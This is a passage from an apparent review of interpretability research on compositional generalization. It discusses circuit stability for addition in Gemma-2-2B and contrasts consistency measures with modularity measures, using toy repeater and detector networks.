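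### Consistent circuits within one model

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, measures consistency in a way that avoids choosing a representation for each phrase. For every connection *e* in a model, he records how much the model's performance on a task changes without it:

*c*(*e*) = average of [*L*(model without *e*) − *L*(model)],

where *L* is the measure of performance. This gives a "soft circuit", a list of how much each connection matters. He then ranks the connections for two versions of the task and calculates the correlation between the rankings. A model with stable circuits has similar rankings for every version.

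Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google with about 79,000 such connections. He divided the problems into 64 groups by how many digits each number had, from one to eight. At a correlation threshold of 0.4, all the groups were linked, which suggests that some components matter for addition in general. At 0.6, they split into roughly five families. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different family from problems with a longer second number, although order doesn't affect a sum.

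The model was also more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Sun argues that a model that had fully learned addition would treat both orders alike, and that the unstable circuits may help to explain the errors. The errors could also have caused the circuits to differ, as with the arithmetic problems in Italian. The numbers also occupy different positions in the two orders, so even a model that added perfectly might need different connections to retrieve them.

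This approach compares kinds of problem within one model, so differences in architecture or pretraining can't explain the result. The approach can also give different predictions for different tests, which a single score for the whole network can't do.

### Consistency and separability

CMI does not measure modularity in the sense used in the weight-mask studies. A network with completely separate parts can have a low CMI if it uses different parts for the same function in different contexts. This difference may explain why the weight-mask studies seem to contradict the claim that modularity predicts generalization. They found networks that separated functions without reusing them and that, on SCAN, seemed to rely on combination-specific weights.

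The toy networks make the difference easier to see: the repeater has one copying part for every "twice" command, while the detector network has a separate part for each. The table shows what each kind of measure could find on familiar commands, assuming that both networks treat a phrase alike in every longer command:

| Measure | Repeater | Detector network |
|---|---|---|
| Are the parts separable? | yes | yes |
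| Does a phrase keep its representation in different sentences? | yes | yes |
| Can a linear operator predict "twice" phrases from their verbs? | yes | yes |
| Does changing the verb have the same internal effect with and without "twice"? | yes | no |

Only the last row distinguishes the networks. In the repeater, changing "walk" to "run" changes the output of the verb part, and the copying part works as before. In the detector network, the same change also turns off one detector and turns on another, but only if "twice" is present. The last row is the closest to what CMI is meant to measure. The second row corresponds to tree projections, which reward a different kind of consistency, between a whole phrase and its surroundings. The third row corresponds to the version of Homomorphism Error in which the operator receives only the verb's vector. The detector network passes this test because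 three verbs are too few to require a general rule.

"Consistency" also covers more than one property. A network may have memorized a phrase whole even if it gives that phrase the same vector in every sentence. A measure meant to predict whether the network can interpret "jump twice" has to compare how "twice" works with different verbs, including verbs that rarely or never occurred with it in training.

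Earlier results fit this view, since the shared adder that Exoo and colleagues found and the successful runs in CTL++ both relied on consistent internal vectors.

Consistent representations do not require shared weights, though. A network with two adders could produce the same internal vector for a given sum whichever adder computed it. The layers after the adders would then respond consistently, while a weight mask would show two separate copies. The choice of layer also matters because, near the output, responding consistently to every change in the input is almost the same as answering correctly. A measure taken there may predict accuracy only because it is another way of measuring accuracy.

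No study seems to have applied both kinds of measure to the same networks. The double-addition experiment would be a convenient place to start, because it includes an ordinary network with largely separate adders and a control in which both pairs of numbers share one adder. Measured separability between the pairs should be higher in the ordinary network, and measured consistency in the hidden layers should be higher in the control.
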